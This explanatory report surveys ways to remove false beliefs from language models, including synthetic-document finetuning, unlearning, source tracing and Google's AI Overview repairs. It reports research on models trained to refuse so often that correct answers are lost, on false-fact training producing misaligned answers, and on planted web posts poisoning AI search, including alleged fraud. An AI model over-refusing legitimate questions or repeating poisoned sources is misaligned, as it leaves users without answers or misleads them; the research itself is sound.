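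The egregious claims were more fragile, so by the same reasoning, absurd claims such as the advice to eat a rock every day should be easier to remove than plausible ones. Bixonimania is more like the invented news events, which even the stricter probes often missed. But the model probably read only a few pages about bixonimania, which would also make it easier to correct. How hard a claim is to remove may depend as much on how many pages supported it as on how absurd it is.

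*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* seems to contradict this because it reports that probabilities near 0 or 1 shifted more than those in the middle. But a claim that starts near zero has more room to rise. In the 8-billion-weight model, the probability of the bad baking advice rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while that of the discovery of a new dwarf planet rose from 0.85 to 0.94. The less plausible claim moved further but still ended up much lower. The post also shows that a claim people find absurd can start well above zero. The probe gave a probability of 0.40 to the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location, and training raised this to 0.94.

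Tian and Rizoiu came closest to testing repair directly, with less encouraging results. When they followed misinformation with truthful text, the models' direct answers recovered but their decisions did not. The truthful text may have been less varied than the documents Slocum and colleagues used. As with knowledge editing, a better test would start with an error a model had learned from the web, and could measure belief depth for both the old claim and the new one.

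Later training could also erode a correction, as instruction tuning eroded some planted brand preferences. Developers would have to recheck their corrections after every update.

### Side effects

Finetuned models tend to bring up the new claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had won approval. In one example, the model mentioned Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding web pages and the marker reduced such mentions but didn't eliminate them. A model corrected about pizza might likewise warn about glue when asked for a lasagne recipe.

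The training also leaves traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after finetuning. When the researchers added the difference to a model's activity, the model wrote text resembling the finetuning documents. They suspect the traces come from a form of overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a narrow set of examples.

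Further training can also weaken a chatbot's general abilities. Apollo found that finetuned models sometimes failed to end their answers and continued with random tokens or text that looked like a web document. This affected 2% to 10% of answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but almost none from Kimi K2.5. In the comments under the post, a co-author reported lower scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following. Another commenter said that a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 kept its abilities when the documents were added before post-training instead. This takes more work, because the developer has to post-train the model again.

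Training on false claims may also blur a model's general distinction between true and false. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a probe estimated the probability that simple statements were true, using the original 8-billion-weight model. It averaged 0.90 for true statements and 0.02 for false ones, a gap of 0.88. Training the model on any one of three false claims reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel-booking conversations instead left it at 0.88, and training on ordinary assistant conversations barely changed it.

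Training on ordinary mathematics problems also narrowed the gap, by 0.13, to 0.75, compared with an average reduction of 0.15 from training on the false claims. Much of the change that the post attributes to the falsehoods could therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text, in which case thousands of true synthetic documents might have a similar effect. The test set had only 40 statements, so small differences mean little.

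*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested something closer to the bixonimania problem. The researchers asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional names, such as Hogwarts, were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Qwen3-8B models finetuned on a single false claim became worse at telling real names from fictional ones, even though their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests did not clearly change. A developer who finetunes a model to recognize an invented disease would need to check that the repair hadn't damaged this ability.

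Training a model to contradict what it learned earlier may also make it behave badly in general. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful or deceptive ones. The misaligned share was 4% after training on slightly wrong mathematics and over 60% after training on the most obviously wrong mathematics.

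The researchers also changed single facts about recent events, using 12 on which the original model strongly favored the truth. For one set of false training answers, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the outcome was true, along with its consequences. Training on the second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the first set, misalignment was greater when a probe still favored the truth more strongly after training. Excluding a fact about Pluto that didn't fit this pattern, the correlation was 0.96 on one of their two sets of questions.

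Synthetic document finetuning also describes a consistent world, so it may carry less of this risk than training on bare answers, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test it. In their experiments, models finetuned on the true version of each fact gave misaligned answers at the normal rate. This is reassuring for the rock advice, where the model probably already favors the truth. It is weaker evidence about a correction that the model strongly "disbelieves", because the researchers chose true facts that the model already favored. For such a correction, a developer should check both the model's answer and a probe. Screening the text beforehand can't replace these checks, because a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and neither it nor the other methods the researchers tried could identify which version would do more harm.

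Researchers have begun using synthetic documents on commercial models too. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash that aimed to shape the model's character rather than correct its facts.

### General training for factual accuracy

A developer can train a model to be more accurate in general instead of writing documents about each error. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did this without human labels. A program scored several possible answers to the same question, either by checking them against a reference source or by measuring the model's confidence in them. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

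A confidence score is a poor way to detect a falsehood that the model has learned well. If the model gives high confidence to the claim that bixonimania is a disease, this kind of training would favor answers containing that claim. Checking against a reference source could catch the mistake, but only if the source covered the subject, and subjects in a data void usually have no entry.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) helps to show what general training changes. The researchers finetuned three small chat models on different kinds of text, then had them write about people, plots and medical terms that were not in that text. A program split each answer into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. These are the results for biographies written by Mistral 7B:

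| Text used for finetuning | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| The model's own writing, with claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| The model's own writing, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own writing, filtered by a probe of its internal activity | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

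The best method raised the share of correct claims from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the answers also became much shorter. Multiplying the averages gives about 19 correct and 44 wrong claims per answer before training, and about 8 correct and 2 or 3 wrong afterwards.

The answers were shorter partly because the researchers had limited the length of the training text. But length doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, since the four finetuned versions wrote answers of similar length and their accuracy ranged from 53% to 77%. The model must have become more selective about which claims to include, because the training text didn't cover the people in the test and so can't have corrected the model's facts about them.

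Wikipedia text worked less well than the model's own writing, even though the model's writing contained more mistakes. This is probably because Wikipedia includes many facts the model never learned, and training on them teaches it to state things it doesn't know. Synthetic documents about unfamiliar subjects could cause the same problem, although they at least repeat each fact many times.

Another approach is to reward a model for right answers, penalize wrong ones and give "I don't know" a score in between. According to *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learns to refuse much faster than to answer correctly. In the first 40 training steps, its rate of false statements fell sharply while its accuracy rose only slightly.

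*KARL* (2026) explains how this can go wrong. A common training method has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1, a refusal 0 and a right answer 1. If six of eight attempts are wrong and two are refusals, the average is −0.75, so training reinforces the refusals. The same happens whenever no attempt is right, which is common early in training. The model can end up refusing so often that it never finds the right answers it could have given.

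Training a model to refuse questions it can't answer can substantially reduce how many questions it answers correctly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information before answering. When 30% of the training questions had no answer, the models refused 52% of the time, and the share of all questions they answered correctly fell from 47% to 31%. Of the questions they tried to answer, they got 59% right, up from 47%. Removing the reward for refusing isn't a good solution either. When *KnowRL* (2025) penalized refusals instead, the model gave significantly more wrong answers.

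Training a model to decline more questions doesn't always reduce the number it answers correctly. *REIN* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to assess its own answers as well as to refuse. The resulting model attempted 90.5% of questions and answered 71.9% of all questions correctly. A model trained with an earlier method, TruthRL, attempted 95.0% but answered only 68.6% of all questions correctly. The REIN model may have learned to choose better among answers it could already produce, as Joshi and colleagues suggested for their truthfulness training.

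General training therefore seems best suited to invented facts, such as the false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 generated, because it can use the model's uncertainty about them. It could also help with a weakly learned false claim, if the model has learned the true answer too or if a refusal is good enough. A false claim that the model produces confidently, however the question is worded, needs training text about that subject.

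## Unlearning the documents that carried the error

Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of the pages from which a model learned a false claim, whereas training on corrected text is meant to outweigh them. The developer identifies the documents responsible and changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on them. This requires knowing which documents caused the error, but not what the correct answer is.

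### The retrained model as the standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning by comparison with a model trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted documents. Training involves random choices, so two retrained models will differ slightly, and the definition has to compare probabilities. Let $X$ be the unlearned model, $Y$ the retrained one, and $S$ any set of possible models, such as all those that recommend glue on pizza. A common version of the definition requires

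$$\Pr[X\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[Y\in S]+\delta$$

and the same with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0, and 10% of retrained models would recommend glue. Then between about 9% and 11% of unlearned models may recommend it too.

The definition does not require an unlearned model to answer correctly. In the bridge example, removing the one page that gives 1913 leaves a model that answers 1931 with high confidence. But removing the only pages about bixonimania, an invented disease, leaves the model with no correct information about it. A model never trained on those pages might still make up symptoms when asked, and so might a perfectly unlearned one. Knowledge editing, by contrast, requires the editor to supply the new answer but not to know where the old one came from.

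Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers also use "unlearning" to mean training a model to refuse questions, scrambling its internal states on a topic, editing facts and filtering answers. Any of these might satisfy a developer who only wants the glue advice to stop. The distinction matters more when interpreting test results, because a model that refuses every question about pizza gets a perfect score on a test that only counts mentions of glue, although a retrained model would give a recipe.

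### Finding the documents

The most direct way to find the source of a claim is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

The tool is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows. For each position in an answer, it looks up where the text from there onwards would fall in the sorted list. The longest match must begin at one of the two entries next to that place. The tool then keeps the matches that are long or contain rare words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the question and answer.

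"Vegetative electron microscopy" would suit this tool well, because the phrase is rare and models repeat it exactly. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The search could return both the badly scanned papers and articles explaining that no such technique exists, and someone would have to read them to tell them apart. It could also miss the source of the glue advice if a model paraphrased it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness in program code, where renaming variables broke up the matches and the true source of longer passages no longer ranked first.

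Influence functions try to measure cause directly. They estimate how much the loss on an answer $z'$ would rise if the developer had trained without a document $z$:

$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Each $\nabla L$ is a gradient, which lists how much the loss on that text changes when each weight changes slightly. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document also makes the answer more likely, and the score is high. The matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the average training loss curves in different directions. It has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model.

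The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. It also scores each document separately. If ten pages repeat the same joke, removing any one of them changes little, so all ten may get low scores even though together they taught the model the claim.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training sentences that taught a model a fact. They trained small models of GPT-2's design, then retrained them without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the original model knew, they ranked training sentences by influence. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves, and at most 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. They cite a similar problem in models with 7 and 35 billion weights, where the supporting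 documents were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

The retrained models also knew more than one might expect. Their accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. By these figures, the original model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts. It lost 261 of them, and some 400 survived the removal. These may have survived because the filter missed some sentences, or because a model can guess a fact from related ones. A popular misconception could survive in the same way, through pages that hint at it without stating it. Bixonimania probably couldn't survive this way, because so few pages mention the name.

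Ordinary keyword search is still better than influence functions at finding documents that state a fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found this using an 8-billion-weight model and the C4 collection. Its influence method was useful, however, for finding text that affected the model's predictions without stating the fact. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traced planted misinformation to its source in finetuning data, but describes doing this for multi-trillion-token pretraining collections as a substantial engineering challenge. For now, a developer would probably do best to search for the claim's distinctive words and have people or a language model read the results.

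### How the methods push a document out

Most methods train the model further on two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the text to forget. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, give the version that also protects retained text, called gradient difference, which minimizes

$$-L_{\text{forget}}+L_{\text{retain}}$$

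Both terms are the usual cross-entropy loss. As a token's probability approaches zero, its loss grows without limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point. It also lowers the probability of every word in the document. Applied to the Reddit comment about glue, it would make the model less likely to write "cheese" and "sauce" in that context, as well as "glue".

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. It compares the model's current probability for each token, $p$, with the probability before unlearning, $p_0$, and minimizes the average of

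$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly the push fades. With $\beta=1$, the push on a token's log-probability starts as strong as in gradient ascent. It drops to 18% of its starting strength when the token is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2% when the token is a hundredth as likely.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity, not its output. Let $h(x)$ be the activity in a chosen layer when the model reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the activity before unlearning. RMU minimizes

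$$\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}})-c\,u\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}})-h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect the retained text. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the model processes text about the unwanted topic. Yoon and colleagues classify this as obfuscation, because a model that had never been trained on the documents would not behave this way. The method also seems a poor fit for the glue comment, since a model that produces noise about pizza is no better than one that recommends glue.

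### A test with false facts

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, came closest to testing whether a model misled by its training data can be repaired. They started with Llama-3 8B, which answered 65.8% of questions about 50 famous people correctly. They used GPT-4 to write 3,000 passages that stated false facts about these people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, mixed with true facts about other subjects. Training on one version of these passages lowered the model's accuracy to 45.7%.

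The researchers then unlearned the passages without giving the model any correct facts about the 50 people. NPO brought accuracy back to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%. A third method, which pushes the model's predictions away from those it made before unlearning (KL in the table), ended at 42.0%. The first three columns below cover questions the model got wrong because of the false passages, and the last covers questions it still answered correctly despite them.

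| Method | True answer came back | New wrong answer | False answer stayed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% | 26.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% | 32.1% |

Gradient ascent made the model stop giving most of the false answers, but the model usually gave different false ones instead. A test that checked only for the planted answer would have missed this.

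NPO could restore true answers because the model had learned them before it was trained on the false passages. In a data void, there would be no true answers to restore. Facts the original model had learned well, such as a person's citizenship, usually came back, while causes of death and awards mostly did not. Recovery also failed when the researchers corrupted the model less selectively, by putting the famous names into Wikipedia passages about other people. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

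Removing the true material from the passages before unlearning them helped the weaker methods. With only the false facts to unlearn, KL reached 57.7% and gradient ascent 47.5%. A developer might therefore unlearn only the glue comment rather than the whole Reddit thread, so that the model doesn't also unlearn the sensible replies.

These results probably make unlearning look easier than it would be for an error from the web. The model was trained on the false passages last, and that training changed only a small set of added weights, the same ones the unlearning methods then adjusted. In ordinary pretraining, true and false pages are mixed together, and both change all the model's weights. Rezaei and colleagues also tested only direct answers, and Tian and Rizoiu found that these can recover while the model's decisions do not.

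### Benchmark results

The most common benchmark, TOFU, also uses text added after pretraining. It has a model learn 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then forget some of them. MUSE does much the same with news articles and Harry Potter books. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the material in WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, comes from the model's general training. But Yoon and colleagues note that WMDP only measures whether scores on dangerous questions fall and does not compare the result with a retrained model.

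*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 1. "Privacy" measures how hard it is to tell whether the model was trained on the text. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Model | Forgetting | General usefulness | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
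| Retrained without the text | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The retrained model, which is the target, scores only 0.31 for forgetting because it can still guess some answers. Gradient difference scores 0.97, which is far too high. An attacker could notice that the resulting model is unnaturally bad at these questions and infer that it once knew the answers.

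NPO ranks low here mainly because of its privacy score, which matters little for a false claim, since nobody is harmed if an outsider can tell that a model once read a joke about pizza. NPO produces strong forgetting and leaves the model almost as useful as before, so for this purpose it looks better than its overall score suggests. This agrees with its success in the test with false facts. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

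Newer methods have improved these numbers. *EvoMU* (2026) reports nearly complete forgetting on a version of TOFU while keeping the model useful. In its comparison, several older methods badly damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep on the MUSE books. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) stop training once the original next word is no longer much more likely than its closest rivals, and get competitive results with a fraction of the usual computation. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that can score higher on forgetting than retrained models, which counts as overshooting by the definition above.

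*Hubble* (2025), which built a set of models for studying memorization, provides a more realistic test because the text was planted during pretraining. It trained one 8-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens that included passages from obscure books and short biographies, and another without the planted text. It then tried to unlearn half of the passages that had appeared 256 times, using three methods, including RMU, and checked whether the model still knew the other half. No method reduced the model's knowledge of the targeted half to that of the model trained without it while preserving the rest of what it knew. All three also damaged its knowledge of the half it was meant to keep. A developer who unlearned satirical articles this way might weaken what the model had learned from real news written in the same style.

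### Unlearned knowledge can return

Even when a model stops giving an answer, the knowledge behind it often remains. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Most of the unlearned models recovered the facts after further training, even when that training was benign. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which unlearned knowledge returned after simply rewording a question or storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. This resembles the recovery of edited facts, but recovery is more worrying when ordinary updates can cause it, because developers routinely train their models further.

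Lee and colleagues found that training a model to behave as if it had never learned something may not remove the knowledge from its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster, so its weights evidently still held much of what it had learned before.

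A new network trained to imitate the same outputs lacked this advantage. This training, called distillation, passes on what a model does but not the abilities it no longer shows. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned the unwanted ability first, with RMU or other standard methods, and then distilled the result into a network with random weights. The new network relearned the ability much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

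Distilling into a completely new network costs a lot of computing, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. At $\alpha=0$ the weights don't change. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, less of the old model remains, and the repair takes longer but the removal lasts better. At the method's strongest, the removal was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

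That is a modest saving for a company that wants to remove one joke. The larger saving is in labelling, because only about 0.01% of the pretraining data needs a label. Distillation also costs little extra when a developer already plans to make a smaller, cheaper model, as many do.

The results were weaker on a real pretrained model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. In a test with the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but lowered scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, using text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They also removed only broad abilities, such as a language or multiplication, so they have not shown that a single false claim can be removed as cleanly.

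### When some of the bad documents are missing

Retraining is a good standard only if the developer has found all the documents that carry the error. Suppose 100 pages repeat a false claim and 20 equally influential pages give the true answer. If the developer finds and removes 80 of the false pages, 20 remain, and the model that best fits the remaining data still gives the false answer a probability of 50%. Unlearning that perfectly imitates retraining would give the same result.

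*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes corrective unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of all the corrupted data when the developer has identified only a sample of it. The method has to generalize from that sample, which ordinary unlearning tries to avoid.

The experiments used image classifiers, not language models. One experiment added a small white pattern to some training images and gave those images a false label, so that the classifier would mislabel any image with the pattern. Another swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Even when 80% of the corrupted images had been identified, retraining without those images did not remove the harm.

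One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the weights that matter much more to the unwanted examples than to the rest. It removed the effect of the white pattern when researchers had identified only 10% of the altered images. But it also lowered the classifier's overall accuracy, and it failed completely on the swapped labels.

The difference may be that a classifier can treat the white pattern separately, while confusion between cats and dogs affects how it recognizes both. If language models behave similarly, a made-up term such as bixonimania might be easier to remove using a sample of its pages than a misconception about a familiar subject. This is speculation, because researchers have hardly tested corrective unlearning on language models. Rezaei and colleagues mention one study, which used GPT-2 to judge the sentiment of text. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*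 (2026) addresses the same problem and repeats the warning that retraining is no longer the right standard.

*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that after researchers unlearned one example in language models, the models either could still answer questions about similar examples or could no longer answer such questions at all. Unlearning the original glue comment could therefore leave the effect of its reposts in place, or damage the model's other advice about pizza.

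### Training a model so that text can be removed later

A developer could also plan for removal before training starts. Gradient routing (2024) masks gradients so that chosen training text changes only a chosen part of the network. If that text later causes problems, the developer can switch off that part and leave the other weights unchanged.

Confining text to a part of the network that can later be switched off works only if somebody has labelled the text in advance, as they might with material on dangerous viruses. Nobody would have labelled an 11-year-old comment about pizza, and a developer who had noticed it could have deleted it before training. Labelling whole sources is more practical. A developer could confine everything from Reddit to one part of the network, but switching that part off would also remove what the model had learned from millions of sincere replies. It would still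 leave a joke that the model had learned from copies on other sites.

Changing the order of the training text gives weaker protection, but it doesn't require developers to foresee a particular error. *Hubble* trained 1-billion-weight models with the planted text appearing during only one quarter of training. The finished model had not memorized the text when it appeared in the first quarter, but memorized more of it when it appeared in the last quarter than when it was spread throughout training. Developers could therefore put their least reliable sources first, though the experiment measured memorized text, not belief in false claims.

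Olmo 3's training does nearly the reverse by placing the quiz questions made from Reddit posts in the second stage, after almost all of the web text. *Hubble* suggests that a model is more likely to retain a sarcastic reply that appears this late in training.

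## Correcting the answer without changing the model

Editing, further training and unlearning all change the weights. A company that runs a chatbot can instead change what the model reads while answering, or stop it from answering some questions. These remedies take effect quickly, and they are the ones that can help when an error comes from a web page the model has just read.

| Remedy | What the company adds | What the system checks |
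|---|---|---|
| Supplying a correct page | An accurate page that the search can find | Whether the page ranks high enough for the question |
| External memory | Written corrections | Whether a correction matches the question |
| Blocking sources | A list of sites, or a classifier for kinds of page | Where a page comes from, or what kind of page it is |
| Suppressing answers | A list of queries, or a classifier for kinds of query | Whether the question matches |
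| System instructions | Text that the model reads before every question | Nothing, because the model has to apply the text itself |

### Google's repairs of 2024

After AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day, Google first removed the overviews for certain queries. PYMNTS's *Google Scrambles to Fix AI After ‘Glue on Pizza’ Glitch* quotes a spokesperson saying in May 2024 that the company was "taking swift action" to do this. Google then announced more than a dozen broader changes and described four kinds of them.

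The first was better detection of nonsensical queries, which should not produce an overview. This would presumably catch "How many rocks should I eat?", but it would not have caught the glue answer, because how to keep cheese on a pizza is a sensible question.

Google also limited satire and humour in the summaries. It did not explain how it recognizes them, and *WISE* (2025) describes automatic satire detection as an open problem.

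The third change limited user-written content, such as the Reddit comment about glue, in answers where it could give misleading advice. Google still allowed forums because it considers them a good source of first-hand information.

Finally, Google stopped showing overviews for the kinds of queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened the rules for health. It already aimed not to show them for hard news.

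Google published no error rates from before and after the repairs. It reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with overviews, but that figure covers harmful or obscene content and would leave out most false answers. The marketing company BrightEdge estimated that the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. According to Roytburg, Google disputed the estimate because BrightEdge had used a narrow set of queries. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the improvement may have come from answering fewer questions.

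Google still withholds overviews from most searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and much lower than average for politically sensitive topics.

### How the glue answer came back

By mid-June 2024 Colin McMillen, a software developer, had found that searching for "how much glue to add to pizza" still produced advice to add glue. 9to5Google reports that the overview now drew on news articles about the original mistake. The Verge got the same result, and also saw the advice in a featured snippet, an older feature that shows a key passage from a web page. Reporters who tried similar searches soon afterwards got no overview, so Google had probably suppressed those queries too.

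Google had already blocked overviews for the queries known to trigger the glue advice, but McMillen worded the search differently. The limits on satire and user-written content didn't help either, because the overview cited Business Insider, a news site. The article accurately reported that Google had recommended glue, but the overview repeated the recommendation without that context.

Blocking the article would have removed a page that explained the error. Roytburg describes the result as a feedback loop, in which each news article about a wrong answer gives the search system another page to draw on. Coverage doesn't always have this effect, since Grok apparently used articles about the hot-dog hoax to identify it as a hoax.

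Suppressing AI Overviews based on a query's wording failed again in January 2026. The Guardian had found that the overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed the overview for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". A search for "lft reference range" (LFT is short for liver function test) still produced one.

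Where Google removed the overviews, users saw short excerpts from ordinary search results instead, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information accurate. Matching queries by meaning would catch more rewordings, but it would also suppress more correct answers.

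### Hoaxes in AI search in 2026

In May 2026 Google changed its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI answers (Gizmodo, *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*). Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the search results. Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced (eWeek, *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*). The definition covers the hot-dog article, whose author set out to fool chatbots, but not the glue comment or an article in The Onion, whose authors weren't trying to influence a search engine.

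Blocking whole sites is difficult because AI search often cites sites where anyone can post. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited sites. A newcomer could open an account and post on 15 of them with little or moderate difficulty. The researchers then published ordinary posts about an invented concept, and 8 of 10 AI search services cited the posts within seven days.

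Nothing else on the web mentioned the concept, so this was a data void, like those Guerra and colleagues created. They found no large difference between ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro in how often the planted pages appeared, though their sample was too small to detect modest differences. Both teams used invented material meant to look serious, so their results don't show how often AI search still mistakes satire for fact.

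People have also reported harm outside experiments. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes being misled by Google's AI answers and a real company's fictional website. The phone numbers listed for a supposed multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer and a taxi service.

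Better sources would not prevent every error. Xu and colleagues split the overviews they collected into 98,020 claims, compared each with the pages cited for it, and found 11.0% unsupported. About 4% of the claims conflicted with the cited page. The other 7% did not appear in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve, so some of those may have been supported.

The sites cited in the overviews were more credible, on average, than the others on the first page of results, but a source's credibility had little to do with whether the overview represented it accurately. Blocking unreliable sites therefore does little to stop overviews from misrepresenting their sources, which is how an accurate Business Insider article turned into advice to use glue.

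### When a page contradicts the model

Golebiewski and boyd's remedy for data voids is to publish good pages, but a good page helps only if the search finds it. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI search gives different answers when someone repeats a query or changes it slightly, so a correction may reach only some users. Sites that blocked Google's AI crawler were also significantly less likely to appear among the sources. A reliable publisher that keeps its articles from AI companies may therefore leave a data void for someone else to fill.

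Even when a model is given the correct page, its weights may favor the false claim it learned in training. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews research on such conflicts. In early experiments, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and whether the model followed the new text depended partly on the name. Later researchers wrote coherent accounts that contradicted what the model had learned, and models readily accepted these when given no other account. A page that explains why glue doesn't belong on pizza may therefore work better than a one-line correction, but a well-written hoax has the same advantage.

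A developer can also make the model rely more on the page. One method, context-aware decoding, predicts each next token $w$ twice, once with the page in the prompt and once without it, and raises the score of tokens that the page made more likely:

$$s(w)=a\log p_{\text{with}}(w)-b\log p_{\text{without}}(w)$$

The settings $a$ and $b$ control how much each prediction counts. Suppose the model gives the bridge's correct opening year, 1931, a probability of 90% and the misprint, 1913, a probability of 10%. When given a page with the misprint, it assigns each year 50%. With both settings at 1, the method raises 1913 to 90%. It would raise the correct year in the same way if the page were right and the model's stored answer wrong. Huang warns that relying more on a page does not necessarily make answers more truthful.

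### When pages contradict each other

A search often returns pages that disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion weights choose between conflicting sources. The researchers used fictional people, places and organizations, so the models had learned nothing about them. Each question came with two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users.

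They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of answer $A$:

$$\text{preference}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

If naming the sources raises an answer from 50% to 60%, the preference for its source is 10 percentage points. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

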